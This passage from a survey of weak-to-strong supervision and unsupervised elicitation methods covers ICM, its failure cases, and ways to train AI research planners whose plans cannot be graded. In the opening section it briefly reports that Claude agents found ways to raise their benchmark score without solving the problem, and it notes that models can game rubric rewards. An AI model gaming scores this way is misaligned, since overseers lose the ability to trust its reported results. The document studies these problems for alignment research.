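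*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported the largest gain. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The agents' best method also succeeded on mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it added half a point, which is within the noise.

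The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem, which was possible because a server with the correct labels scored every attempt. A task that nobody can grade would have no such server, so no one could calculate a PGR.

### Labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without a supervisor altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a base model label a dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others. It works like this:

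1. Give about eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example, or return to one that already has a label.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples and take the label it finds most probable.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
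6. Repeat until the dataset is labelled, then fine-tune the model on it.

The score for a set of labels is

U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ its label and α a constant. The second term is there because labelling everything "true" would also make every label easy to predict. A contradiction might be two different answers to one question that both have the label "true".

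Suppose a model must label four claims true or false: water boils at 70 °C on Everest, at 100 °C on Everest, at 95 °C in Denver, and at 100 °C in Denver. Labelling only the 70 °C and 95 °C claims true is consistent, and someone who knows about air pressure could predict each label from the rest. Labelling only the two 100 °C claims true is just as consistent, since it fits the belief that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. The method picks the right set only if the first pattern is more probable under the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this condition precise by proving that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the truth well.

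On Llama 3.1 models, the labels worked about as well as correct ones:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) |
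| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

In the third row, the "correct" answer was the majority view of four people, so the result shows only better prediction of human opinion. The last row is more interesting, because people scored only 60% on that task. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model scored the assistant as equal on average to one trained with human labels, but worse at mathematics and programming.

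They also designed a task to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because that rule was unrelated to what the model had learned about good poems.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the gap between an unaided base model and one shown many correct labels. Repeatedly feeding the model its own predictions, while removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100%. So these benchmarks are easy to do well on. On the blog posts, the unaided model scored about 75% in their tests, compared with about 65% in the original tests.

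They also found more serious problems. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaked information because it used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. When they ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. When they increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, training on correct labels gained about 10 points of accuracy, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing. They didn't test ICM itself at that size.

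Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods under harder conditions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning. The methods also gave about as much confidence to political value judgements as to arithmetic. The study covers prompting and probes of a model's internal activity, including a method related to ICM that takes less compute, but no fine-tuning. ICM probably has the same weakness, since it also searches for whatever pattern is easiest for the model to predict.

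### A research plan that nobody can grade

Developers already train models to write research plans, using criteria taken from published papers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, draw the question from a paper's aims and the criteria from its methods, because a model can otherwise score well by paraphrasing the question. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts judged that a trained model's plans met 79.8% of the criteria, up from 73.8% before training. But the experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, so part of the gain may come from plans that mention more things. Developers can't take criteria for the ageing plan from a paper by someone who has already succeeded, because there is no such paper.

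**Averaging over experts.** The laboratory could collect plans from many researchers, fine-tune a model on them and sample at low temperature. This might remove individual oversights, such as a missing control group, and could combine an immunologist's knowledge with a statistician's. But if nearly all the researchers wrongly assume that a result in mice will hold in people, the model will assume it too, so agreement among the experts does not show that the plan is right. A better test is whether the model's plans beat the best individual expert's on questions settled after the model's training data end. The laboratory should look separately at cases where most experts had backed the wrong approach.

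In **weak-to-strong training**, experts would grade plans as best they can, and a stronger model would train on the grades. The model would have to disagree with the experts sometimes to be useful, but it could be wrong when it does. Suppose the experts judge correctly whether 70 of 100 proposed steps will work, and the model disagrees with them on 20. If the model is right about 15 of those, it gets 80 steps right. If it is right about only 5, it gets 60. The laboratory could check by running short experiments on the 20 disputed steps. It could also plant flaws that the experts are known to miss and see whether the model catches them.

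**Self-consistent labels.** The model would compare pairs of plans and judge consistently which is more likely to succeed. But it might rank the plans by how much they resemble a successful grant application, and those labels would be just as consistent. To detect this, the laboratory could rewrite a weak plan in polished prose, or attach a famous name to it, and check that its rank stays the same. It could also add pairs that nobody could rank on the information given, and check that the model's confidence drops. A ranking that passes these checks could still be wrong, so the laboratory would also need pilot experiments on pairs where the model's ranking differs from the experts'. The pilots would test only the early steps of a plan, and it would take the full ten years to find out whether the whole plan slows ageing.
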